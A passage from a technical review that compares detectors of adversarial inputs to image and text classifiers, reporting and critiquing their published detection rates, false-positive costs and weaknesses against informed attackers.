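| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | 59.5 / 52.3 / 48.7% | 68.3 / 53.8 / 41.1% | 73.3 / 74.7 / 72.8% |

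The two detectors that alter the image showed a clear downward trend, but the Mahalanobis detector hardly changed, and it improved slightly against BIM. Mu and colleagues, however, describe a clear downward trend for all three.

Feature squeezing was set to an FPR of 5%, so its sensitivity is roughly twice its accuracy, less 95 percentage points. This gives about 24%, 10% and 2% for AutoAttack as the perturbation grows, and close to zero for MI-FGSM at 16/255.

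The detection filter's accuracy of 39.7% is possible only if it flags clean images at least 20.6 percentage points more often than attacked ones. Its FPR must therefore be above 20%, so even its better results at 4/255 come with many false positives.

Their own detector did much better, with an accuracy of at least 97% in all 12 tests on this network. It compares the image's high-level features with those of a training image that has the same predicted label, and doesn't alter the image. But it has to be trained on examples of attacks, and they didn't test it against attackers who knew about it.

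### Attackers who know about the probe

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attacker would struggle to make an adversarial image that withstands noise, but they didn't try to make one. In 2019, Yu and colleagues had already used an informed attacker to make adversarial images on ImageNet that were at least as stable under noise as clean ones. They concluded that a noise test isn't enough by itself.

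But those images lay unusually far from any decision boundary, so Yu and colleagues added a second test, which flags an image if its label is too hard to change with a gradient attack. A²D relies on the opposite assumption, that attacked images are easier to change. Each assumption may hold for a different kind of attacker. Together, the two tests caught at least 49% of informed attacks at an FPR of 20%. Yu and colleagues present this as progress because earlier detectors had caught none, but few services could accept refusing a fifth of their clean images.

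Roth and colleagues reported better results against their own informed attacker, with their test catching 71% to 81% of adversarial inputs at false positive rates of 2.8% to 4.5%. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that other researchers later used a stronger attack to expose flaws in the test.

Kalita and Singh measured how much harder an attack becomes when it must also evade the detector. They ran PGD on four CIFAR-10 networks, giving no, moderate or high priority to keeping the prediction stable under the six alterations.

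| Attack size | Priority on stability | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 4/255 | none | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | high | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | none | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | high | 9% | 0.05 |

At high priority, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, but more than 90% of the attacks also failed to fool the classifier. These AUROCs understate the detector's performance because they include the failed attacks. They mostly show that the detector doesn't flag very stable images that the classifier still labels correctly. The few attacked images that did fool the classifier were still less stable than the other attacked images, and the consistency score separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.82.

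The moderate setting is the greater threat. At 8/255, the attacker still fools the classifier 86% of the time, while the detector's AUROC falls to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tested only one kind of informed attack, limited to 20 steps, and say that a stronger one might avoid the trade-off altogether.

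## Experiments with detectors built on explanation maps

A classifier can be equally confident about two images for different reasons. Suppose a small two-class network computes its predicted class's lead over the other class by adding one contribution from each of four pixels.

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Lead | MSP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.982 |
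| Attacked | 5 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 4 | 0.982 |

The MSP, margin and entropy are the same for both images, so no threshold on them can separate the two. But the pixel contributions are very different. In the attacked image, two perturbed pixels contribute strongly towards the wrong class, while two that still show the original object contribute against it. An explanation map might show this conflict.

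The result depends on which explanation map is used. This network is linear, so a plain gradient map contains only the network's weights, which are the same for every image. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives the contributions in the table.

### Measuring the spread of a map

ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), a detector by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), relies on attributions being more spread out in attacked images. To make the map, it sets one pixel value at a time to 0, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

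φᵢ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x₍ᵢ₎)_c

Here c is the predicted class and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with value i set to 0. In the example above, removing any one pixel from the clean image lowers the probability by 0.03, while in the attacked image the effect ranges from a fall of 0.71 to a rise of 0.02. The simplest version of the detector flags an image if the interquartile range of its map, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is too wide. Computing the map this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 extra runs of the classifier, one for each value.

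This version still depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, a small change Δm in the lead changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)Δm. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.018 at a lead of 4 and 0.000006 at a lead of 12, so the same conflict between pixels produces a map nearly 3,000 times flatter when an attack produces very high confidence. Yang and colleagues found that the simple version indeed works mainly on attacks near the decision boundary. The formula also suggests that clean images with low confidence will have widely spread maps, in which case the detector would reject many of the clean images that an MSP threshold rejects.

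The multi-layer version avoids the softmax by also making maps for individual neurons in the hidden layers. Each map records how much a neuron's activation changes when a pixel value is removed. This needs no further runs because the masked images have already passed through those layers. A logistic regression combines the spreads of all these maps into one score. It learns its weights from attacked and clean images, so this version needs examples of attacks.

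Yang and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each attack, they trained it on 1,000 attacked images paired with their clean originals and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. The table gives its sensitivity on two CIFAR-10 networks at fixed false-positive rates. The JSMA attack changes only a few pixels, and the Boundary attack uses only the predicted labels.

| Attack | ResNet, 1% FPR | ResNet, 5% FPR | DenseNet, 1% FPR | DenseNet, 5% FPR |
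|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carlini-Wagner | 86% | 98% | 33% | 84% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| FGSM | 82% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| JSMA | 46% | 82% | 12% | 72% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Boundary | 92% | 99% | 31% | 89% |

The detector's results are very good at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% on the DenseNet it misses at least two-thirds of the adversarial inputs from four of the six attacks. Its AUROC for those four attacks is between 0.964 and 0.980, so this is another case where detection is weak at a strict threshold despite a high AUROC.

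#### Small attacks and large ones

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the attack and kept the detector fixed. They trained one detector on PGD attacks with sizes drawn at random from 1/255 to 8/255, and another on Carlini-Wagner attacks with a range of confidence settings. They tested each on a weak, a mixed and a strong version of its attack, all on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The last column shows results for the Mahalanobis detector trained on the same data.

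| Attack | ML-LOO AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR | Mahalanobis, 5% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD, size 0.005 (about 1.3/255) | 0.767 | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| PGD, mixed sizes | 0.953 | 60% | 77% | 45% |
| PGD, size 0.03 (about 7.7/255) | 0.996 | 89% | 98% | 89% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.711 | 12% | 21% | 10% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 25% | 42% | 14% |
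| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 50 | 0.988 | 87% | 94% | 90% |

At the same false-positive rate, both detectors were far more sensitive to larger attacks, whereas a low-MSP threshold did worse against larger PGD attacks.

On weak attacks, ML-LOO's detection rate depended heavily on its training examples. It caught 98% of Carlini-Wagner images at a 5% FPR when trained on that attack at a single strength, but only 21% when trained on mixed strengths. The test images seem to be the same in both cases, because a rival detector gets identical scores on them. Detection also transferred unevenly between attacks. A detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images caught 96% of DeepFool attacks at a 5% FPR, but only 48% of PGD and 14% of FGSM attacks. The Mahalanobis detector did better on FGSM, at 22%.

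### Learning what normal maps look like

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can train on clean maps alone. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, did this on MNIST:

1. They computed a plain gradient map for every training image and sorted the maps by predicted digit.
2. For each digit they trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer (here, 784 numbers down to 64) and tries to rebuild it.
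3. For a new image, they passed its map to the autoencoder for the predicted digit and flagged the image if the rebuilt map differed too much from the original.

When an attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the detector compares the image's explanation map with those of genuine 8s. The autoencoder has not learned to reconstruct such a map, so the reconstruction error should be large.

Detection improved with attack size, at least for FGSM. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.05, the average AUROC over the ten digits was above 0.95 for FGSM and above 0.97 for PGD. At 0.1, it was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. Ko and Lim also report that accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.9% for FGSM and from 98.4% to 99.0% for PGD as the size increased from 0.1 to 0.3. These attacks are large for colour photographs (0.1 is about 25/255) but common for MNIST.

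The accuracy figures are hard to turn into a false-positive rate (FPR). Ko and Lim attacked all 70,000 MNIST images and kept the successful attacks, but took their clean images from the test set of 10,000. If nearly every attack succeeded and they used all these images, the mixture had about seven attacked images for every clean one. Flagging everything would then score about 87.5%, and an accuracy of 99.0% would be compatible with an FPR of almost 8%. The share of attacked images also grows as more attacks succeed, which by itself can raise the accuracy of a detector that is better at recognizing attacked images than clean ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of attacked to clean images.

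#### Five maps and fifty small detectors

Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExAD*, tried six kinds of map and dropped the plain gradient because it performed unacceptably on their validation images. The other five were:

- gradient times input
- Integrated Gradients
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the winning class's score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels
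- pattern attribution, a variant of LRP that uses learned patterns

Different thresholds may explain why Vardhan and colleagues' results for plain gradients disagree with Ko and Lim's. Vardhan and colleagues allowed each of their autoencoders a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and a detector with a good AUROC can still have low sensitivity at that rate.

ExAD uses five types of map and has one small detector for each combination of map type and class, so a ten-class problem needs 50 detectors. When the classifier assigns a class to an image, each of the five detectors for that class checks one map, and ExAD flags the image if any of them classifies its map as abnormal. One version, ExAD-CNN, is trained on maps of both clean and attacked images. The other, ExAD-AE, uses autoencoders trained on maps of clean images.

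Because any one detector can raise the alarm, false alarms can add up across detectors. If five detectors each flag 0.2% of clean images, together they flag between 0.2%, when they all flag the same images, and 1.0%, when they never overlap. Independent errors would give 1 − 0.998⁵, also about 1.0%. On the test sets, ExAD-AE flagged 0.62% of clean images on MNIST, 0.85% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.82% on CIFAR-10, so the detectors for the five maps mostly made different mistakes. This variety makes the ensemble harder to evade but also increases its false alarms. With a more common limit of 1% per detector, the total could reach 5%.

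ExAD-AE detected 100% of attacks in 17 of 18 tests and 99% in the other. ExAD-CNN detected at least 98% in each test. There are three reasons to read these figures cautiously.

The attacks were mostly strong. The two iterative attacks with a fixed perturbation limit, BIM and a version with momentum, used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which on CIFAR-10 is almost ten times the usual 8/255. The ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack was much smaller, with an average ℓ2 distance of 1.19, and ExAD-AE still detected every case. Each test had only about 100 attacked images, so a perfect result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 97%. Vardhan and colleagues also did not vary the size of any attack.

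The false-positive rates also cover only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly, which are easier than those a real service would receive. If the classifier mistakes a clean image of a cat for a dog, the detector compares the image's explanation map with those of real dogs, just as it would for an attacked cat. On CIFAR-10 the classifier mislabelled 15.5% of clean images. If ExAD-AE flagged all of them, it would refuse about 16% of clean images instead of 0.82%. Refusing a wrong answer is often useful, but the operator would still have to handle the alarm.

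ExAD-CNN's performance depends on the attacks used to train it. When trained only on the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, it detected 86% of momentum attacks on Fashion-MNIST and 87% of JSMA attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Adding the map back to the image

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, use the map to alter the image instead of inspecting the map itself. Their detector computes a Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted class, lays it over the image with weight θ, and classifies the result. If the label has changed, it flags the image. The heat map should highlight the object in a clean image and leave the label unchanged, but in an attacked image it may highlight some other region and change the label.

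Ye and colleagues tested on ImageNet photographs, using FGSM and the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, but did not state the attack sizes. They left out CIFAR-10, partly because the maps are poor on images of 32 × 32 pixels. They report the percentage of clean images that keep the right label. This is 100% at θ = 0, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus the reported percentage. Each cell below lists clean images refused, FGSM attacks caught and Carlini-Wagner attacks caught.

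| Map weight θ | VGG16, map only | ResNet-50, map only | ResNet-50, map and colour shift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 7.4 / 88.2 / 68.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.2 / 18.4 / 30.4% | 14.8 / 22.2 / 27.2% | 6.4 / 89.2 / 72.8% |
| 0.3 | 21.8 / 53.5 / 63.8% | 48.3 / 66.5 / 64.1% | 14.3 / 90.2 / 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.5 / 68.4 / 76.8% | 76.3 / 83.3 / 77.2% | 26.1 / 90.2 / 78.3% |

When the detector uses only the explanation map, a higher weight makes it catch more attacks but also refuse more clean images, just as stronger probe noise does. On ResNet-50 at θ = 0.5, it catches 77.2% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and refuses 76.3% of clean images, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

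The last column adds a step that subtracts the average training colour from each channel. Most of the detection comes from this step. With it and no map, the detector catches 88.2% of FGSM attacks and refuses 7.4% of clean images. Adding a light map (θ = 0.1) raises detection of Carlini-Wagner attacks by 4.3 points and slightly reduces the share of clean images refused. Raising θ to 0.5 improves detection by another 5.5 points but increases the share of clean images refused by 19.7 points.

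Ye and colleagues also tried swapping the red and blue channels. On VGG16, the swap alone caught 53.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, and adding the map at θ = 0.1 reduced that to 47.8%. Their best results are therefore better evidence about colour changes, a type of input alteration covered in the previous section, than about explanation maps.

### Why clean images get unusual maps

A map can change a lot when the prediction barely changes. Take a function of one pixel:

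f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(100x)

A gradient map depends on a function's slope, and small ripples that hardly affect the function's value can change its slope a lot. For example, if f(x) = x + sin(100x)/100, moving x from 0 to 0.031 raises f by just 0.031, but the gradient, 1 + cos(100x), falls from 2 to almost 0. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values and block negative ones, the gradient can also jump when a unit switches on or off.

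Vardhan and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to a clean picture of a trainer. The predicted label did not change, but the LRP map became visibly noisier, and they accept that such an image could trigger a false alarm. The effect seems to depend on the kind of map, since the coarse heat map in the radiology study stayed steady under random noise.

Ordinary file processing can have a more drastic effect. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that tells AI-generated product photographs from real ones and ran 3,000 images through eight combinations of file format and compression settings. The median image's probability moved by only 0.0001, but 33.0% of the images crossed the decision threshold under at least one combination. They measured only the classifier's output in this test, not explanation maps. But a detector like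 ExAD checks a map that explains the predicted class, so when an image crossed the threshold, the detector would receive a map for a different class and compare it with different examples, even though nobody had attacked the image.

Kuturin and colleagues also checked whether 17 kinds of map reflect what the classifier uses. They deleted the region each map highlighted and measured how much the classifier's score changed. As controls, they used maps that ignore the classifier, such as random ones. On images with a small AI edit, 12 of the 17 beat the controls, and on fully generated images 8 did. With an earlier version of the classifier, which called 96 of 100 edited images real, they found no advantage for any map over a random one. A detector built on maps that do no better than random ones would be learning patterns that have little to do with the prediction, so there would be no particular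 reason to expect an attack on the prediction to disturb them.

Computing the explanation map can itself add noise. In *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied language models that classify census and hospital records written out as text. Their detector compares the attention weights a model puts on features that matter for the task, such as occupation, with those it puts on other features, such as native country, and flags records with an unusual ratio. When they replaced the attention weights with Integrated Gradients, the scores of clean and attacked records overlapped more, and the AUROC of the full system fell from 0.91 to 0.86 on the hardest attack. They attribute this to the finite number of steps in the Integrated Gradients calculation. Integrated Gradients also took 612 milliseconds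 per record, compared with 0.31 for attention.

Some of this instability comes from the classifier. Yang and colleagues cite findings that gradient-based maps are more stable in adversarially trained networks. Such training might therefore reduce false alarms from map detectors, as it did for margin-based detectors, but it would likewise require retraining the model.

### AmI, and one setting that changes everything

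*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) introduced AmI, which detects attacks on face recognition. AmI finds the neurons that respond to features people recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then makes a second version of the network in which those neurons are stronger and the others weaker, and flags a photograph if the two versions classify it as different people. The paper reported that AmI caught 85% to 98% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

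Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could not reproduce those figures with the published settings. AmI strengthens a neuron's value v according to

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))v

where σ is the standard deviation of the relevant neurons' values. A smaller β strengthens them more. For a neuron one standard deviation above the minimum, the total multiplier is 1.17 at the default β of 60, 1.27 at β = 8 and 1.33 at β = 5.

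These modest differences had large effects. At the default setting, AmI caught 19% of one kind of patch attack, compared with 97% in the original paper. It caught 66% of FGSM attacks instead of 91%, and 61% of BIM attacks instead of 90%. Ma and Ye matched all six published figures exactly, but only by choosing β separately for each test, with values from 8 to 19, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

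The published test set contained only adversarial inputs, so it could not show what a smaller β costs. Ma and Ye ran Carlini-Wagner attacks at two settings and counted the outcomes:

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inputs that fooled the network | 13 | 1,320 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 (77%) | 1,320 (100%) |
| Inputs that did not fool the network | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 (0.2%) | 4,948 (92%) |

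At β = 5, AmI misses nothing because it flags nearly everything. The two runs differ in size, and β can't affect whether an attack fools the original network, so the extra 2,441 inputs in the second run must account for most of the successful attacks. That makes the two sensitivities hard to compare. But the rise in false alarms can't be due to the extra inputs. Only 1,134 of them failed to fool the network, so even if AmI flagged every one, it must also have flagged at least 3,814 of the original 4,251, or 90%. (These inputs are failed attacks, not untouched photographs, so the true rate for clean images could differ.)

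Ma and Ye also report that AmI's results depend on the operating system and the deep learning framework. AmI detected two of three successful attacks with PyTorch on Windows, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac and none of four with Caffe on Linux. On Windows it also flagged all three inputs that had not fooled the network. These samples are too small to establish a rate for any system. The PyTorch and Caffe versions of the face-recognition network also differ in accuracy, so part of the difference may come from the classifier. The evidence that results depend on β is much more convincing because it comes from thousands of inputs.

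### Does finding the changed words help?

Text is a good place to test whether a better explanation makes a better detector, because the experimenter knows exactly which words the attacker changed. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) ran this test on film reviews, business reviews and news articles, using two language models and three attacks. Two of the attacks replace whole words, and the third, DeepWordBug, changes characters.

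Tuck and Verma's detector ranks the words by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time and measures how far each mask moves the model's internal representation of the text. A small network then uses these movements and the importance scores to classify the text as adversarial or not. Tuck and Verma compared four ways to rank the words: gradients, attention, a mixture of both, and random choice.

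Attacked texts were less stable than clean texts when the detector masked some of their words. Their representations moved 1.93 times as far when the detector used gradients to choose the words, and 1.88 times as far when it chose them at random. The instability therefore seems to extend over the whole text, not just the words changed by the attacker or highlighted by the explanation.

Yet detection did improve with a better ranking of the words. Averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, accuracy was 88.5% with gradients, 79.1% with attention and 77.5% with random words. Tuck and Verma scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the changed words, then correlated that score with the detector's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler, the two word-level attacks. For DeepWordBug it was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, although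 the detector caught that attack well. By dataset, the correlation was 0.90 for news, 0.72 for business reviews and 0.26 for film reviews, the last of which was not significant.

Finding the changed words is associated with better detection for some attacks, but it isn't necessary and may not cause the improvement. The detector receives the importance scores as well as the movements, and the gradient scores carry information about confidence. They come from the gradient of the loss for the predicted class, which with two classes is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class, so an uncertain prediction gives larger scores. The random ranking gives every chosen word a score of 1, which carries no information about confidence. A test that used gradients to choose the words but withheld the scores would show how much of the gain comes from the explanation.

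Tuck and Verma measured accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts without fixing a false-positive rate. They studied how many words the attacker changed, but only for its effect on the ranking. When the attacker had changed one to six words, gradients placed more than 80% of them in the top 20. The attention ranking got much worse beyond six changes and found fewer than 40% of the changed words in the most heavily altered texts.

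### Attackers who target the map

If a detector inspects the map, an attacker can try to control the map too. Vardhan and colleagues tested ExAD-CNN against attackers who tried to make one of its five maps look normal while keeping the wrong label. These attacks usually defeated the detector that used the targeted map. For example, the detector based on gradient times input caught only 19% of the attacks aimed at it.

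Attacking one map also weakened detectors built on similar maps. When the attacker targeted LRP, the detector based on guided backpropagation caught only 18% of attacks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients form a separate family, and when the attacker targeted either of them, the three detectors outside that family still caught more than 85%. The ensemble flags an input if any one detector does, so it still caught 89% to 99.7% of attacks on average, depending on which map the attacker targeted. Its worst result on a single dataset was 81%, on CIFAR-10.

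Vardhan and colleagues also tried to fool all five maps at once and failed, partly because each map needed different optimisation settings and the computation often ran out of memory. These obstacles make such an attack harder, but a more patient attacker might succeed.

Earlier research had shown that someone can also do the opposite, changing an image's explanation map drastically without changing its label. This manipulation threatens specificity, and an attacker could use it to overload human reviewers with harmless images. Vardhan and colleagues recognise that ExAD might flag such images, and say that a service that wants to accept them would need more robust maps.

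The attention detector of Sardar and colleagues, which relies on a single signal, had an AUROC of 0.78 against an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker kept the attention ratio looking normal, the AUROC fell to 0.55, little better than guessing.

The full system also uses an isolation forest, which flags records whose internal representation is easy to separate from the others. The isolation forest scored 0.95 against PGD but only 0.65 against realistic changes to a record's values, while attention scored 0.62 and 0.78 on the same two attacks. Combining the two signals gave 0.94 and 0.91. The informed attacker lowered the combined score on realistic changes to 0.79, and reading attention from a randomly chosen layer raised it to 0.86.

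The combined figures are surprisingly high. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, combining AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.78 would give at most about 0.81, but the reported figure is 0.91. Under the informed attack, where the isolation forest scored 0.64 and attention 0.55, the maximum would be about 0.65, but the reported figure is 0.79. To reach the reported results, the two signals must offset each other's errors on the same records. They may do so here, but might not give the same benefit on another dataset.

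## Tests that ran both kinds of detector on the same attacks

A map detector may score better than a confidence detector only because it was tested on easier attacks or a different network. A fair comparison would test both on the same network, attacks and clean images. The few studies that come close to doing this reach different conclusions, partly because they treat confidence differently.

### One dose of noise, two measurements

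Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add noise to an image once and measure how much it changes both the prediction and the explanation map. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It adds Gaussian noise to the input x to make a copy, x′.
2. It computes the prediction sensitivity, δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁, where Z is the list of logits.
3. It computes the attribution sensitivity, δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁, where IG is the Integrated Gradients map.
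4. It compares each number with its own threshold.

Bhusal and colleagues set PASA's thresholds using only clean images. They measured both sensitivities on 5,000 training images and chose thresholds that gave an FPR of 1%, 5% or 10% on held-out images. But tuning PASA still requires examples of attacks, because they tried several noise levels and kept the one that detected attacks best. For CIFAR-10 they chose 15% of the pixel range, or about 38 steps on the 255-step scale, while Kalita and Singh used only 2.6 steps.

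On MNIST, noise changes the output more for attacked images than for clean ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it changes the output less for attacked images, so PASA flags images whose output is unusually stable under noise. Larger attacks push images further from the decision boundary, where noise has even less effect, so PASA catches them more easily.

Bhusal and colleagues give two incompatible versions of PASA's final decision rule. In one, PASA flags an image if either measurement is abnormal, and in the other only if both are. If each threshold alone flags 5% of clean images, the first rule flags between 5% and 10% of them and the second at most 5%. They do compare false positive rates on test images with the intended rates, and PASA's were closer to the intended rates than those of the other detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

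#### Does the map add anything?

The two measurements overlap. Integrated Gradients values add up to the difference between the class's score F for the image and its score for the reference image. If both maps explain the same class, the changes in the map must therefore add up to the change in that score, which gives

δ₂ ≥ |F(x′) − F(x)|

Bhusal and colleagues argue that in a one-layer network δ₂ is roughly proportional to the change in the score. If that were exactly true of deep networks, the map would add no information beyond the score. Any benefit from using the map must come from changes in it that largely cancel out in the score.

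To measure that benefit, they ran each half of PASA alone and averaged its AUROC over all the attacks:

- On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the prediction half did better.
- On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the map half did better and almost matched the full detector.
- On CIFAR-100, the two halves were about equal.
- On ImageNet, both halves did worse alone, and combining them helped considerably.

This is the most direct comparison of the two signals in these studies, and the signals perform about equally well. Bhusal and colleagues add that they respond to different types of attack, which would explain why combining them helps.

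#### Results by attack size

Bhusal and colleagues also compared PASA with detectors that use only one of the signals. Feature squeezing and the noise test from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* measure changes in the softmax output. U-LOO, a simplified version of ML-LOO that needs no examples of attacks, measures the spread of values in an Integrated Gradients map. The table gives results on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with AUROC first and sensitivity at a nominal FPR of 5% second. The comparison used only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly.

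| Attack and ℓ∞ size | Feature squeezing | Softmax change under noise | Map spread (U-LOO) | PASA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.25 / 1.8% | 0.14 / 0% | 0.62 / 10.8% | 0.83 / 25.2% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0.16 / 1.3% | 0.14 / 0% | 0.65 / 11.1% | 0.93 / 61.0% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 0.13 / 0.2% | 0.14 / 0% | 0.68 / 16.4% | 0.98 / 95.2% |
| PGD, 64/255 | 0.16 / 0.1% | 0.14 / 0% | 0.72 / 17.9% | 0.98 / 100% |
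| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.76 / 33.1% | 0.72 / 15.4% | 0.55 / 5.3% | 0.87 / 22.9% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.81 / 36.0% | 0.78 / 14.8% | 0.53 / 4.8% | 0.97 / 97.1% |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 0.76 / 12.9% | 0.76 / 12.0% | 0.60 / 5.7% | 0.98 / 100% |
| FGSM, 64/255 | 0.84 / 24.3% | 0.83 / 20.0% | 0.53 / 0.2% | 0.98 / 100% |

PASA improves steadily as attack size increases, and it far outperforms the other detectors from 16/255 upwards. Its lead is less clear at 8/255, where it has a higher AUROC than feature squeezing against FGSM but catches fewer attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

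Under PGD, the softmax output carries plenty of information about the attacks, even though the map-only detector seems to beat both softmax detectors easily. The noise test's AUROC of 0.14 means that it usually scores clean inputs as more suspicious than attacked ones. If it flagged small changes instead of large ones, its AUROC would be 0.86, higher than U-LOO's at every perturbation size and slightly higher than PASA's at 8/255.

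Reversing the test wouldn't fully solve the problem, because its AUROC for FGSM at 8/255 would fall from 0.72 to 0.28. PASA does well on both attacks using one direction. However, it differs from the noise test in its use of logits instead of probabilities, the direction of its thresholds and its use of a map, and the table can't show which difference matters most.

### A detector that needs only probabilities

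Yue, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for detecting adversarial inputs without explanation maps in *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection*. Their detector, Multi-scale Input Sensitivity (MSIS), uses only the classifier's output probabilities and beat PASA in all 12 of their main tests.

MSIS makes ten noisy copies at each of four noise strengths. For each strength, it computes the same score as the softmax noise test in the PASA study, averaged over the ten copies. It computes this average once with ordinary softmax and once after dividing the logits by a "temperature" of 5.

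The higher temperature helps because softmax shrinks changes in very confident predictions. Suppose noise cuts a wrong class's logit lead from 12 to 8 in a two-class problem. The MSP barely moves, from 0.99999 to 0.9997. If the logits are first divided by 5, it falls from 0.92 to 0.83, which is easy to detect.

Combining the four noise strengths with the two temperatures gives eight numbers, and a ninth measures how much the output differs between temperatures. A logistic regression learns to separate clean from attacked images using all nine. Its weights differ between attacks, which implies that Yue and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. This comparison favours MSIS because it learns from attacked images, while PASA takes its thresholds from clean ones.

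Except in the last row, each cell below gives AUROCs for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, in that order. FGSM and PGD used ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. The reconstruction detector rebuilds the image from its pixels and frequencies and checks for errors. The last row gives the share of attacks that succeeded, and the AUROCs exclude failed attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
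|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.776 / 0.668 / 0.875 | 0.857 / 0.980* / 0.875 | 0.781 / 0.605 / 0.848 | 0.848 / 0.922* / 0.851 |
| Energy | 0.818 / 0.734 / 0.851 | 0.861 / 0.988* / 0.803 | 0.777 / 0.645 / 0.742 | 0.692 / 0.929* / 0.828 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.825 / 0.722 / 0.633 | 0.778 / 0.976* / 0.893 | 0.708 / 0.522 / 0.808 | 0.880 / 0.966* / 0.749 |
| Reconstruction | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.488 | 0.639 / 0.552 / 0.504 | 0.508 / 0.502 / 0.503 | 0.614 / 0.538 / 0.503 |
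| Mahalanobis | 0.551 / 0.539 / 0.508 | 0.849 / 0.977 / 0.629 | 0.658 / 0.634 / 0.628 | 0.820 / 0.970 / 0.556 |
| PASA | 0.760 / 0.684 / 0.916 | 0.817 / 0.623 / 0.628 | 0.550 / 0.585 / 0.536 | 0.816 / 0.560 / 0.508 |
| MSIS | 0.970 / 0.978 / 0.977 | 0.984 / 0.991 / 0.905 | 0.879 / 0.760 / 0.839 | 0.987 / 0.983 / 0.855 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 58% / 81% / 93% | 87% / 100% / 100% | 80% / 97% / 100% | 99% / 99% / 99% |

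The asterisks mark scores that ranked attacked images as safer than clean ones. For each attack, Yue and colleagues checked the direction of the score on the training images and reversed it if necessary. Reversing the score changed MSP's AUROC for PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 0.020 to 0.980.

The images used for scoring were not used to choose the direction, so this is a fair way to measure how much information MSP contains, but it assumes that the defender knows which attack is coming. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, a detector that always treats low MSP as suspicious averages 0.584 over the three attacks, compared with 0.904 when it can change direction for PGD.

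PASA beat MSP in only two of the 12 tests, and would have won four if MSP had to keep its usual direction. PASA also did worse here than in the original study by Bhusal and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255, its AUROC was 0.760 for FGSM and 0.684 for PGD, compared with 0.87 and 0.83 in that study. The gap could be due to differences between the networks, which each group trained itself, or to the choice of noise level, which affects PASA's results.

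To catch 95% of attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, MSIS had to reject between 7.8% and 13.5% of clean images. Yue and colleagues attribute these false positives mostly to clean images that were ambiguous or near class boundaries. When they compressed both clean and attacked images as JPEGs, MSIS's AUROC dropped to between 0.51 and 0.63.

### Two very different figures for MSP

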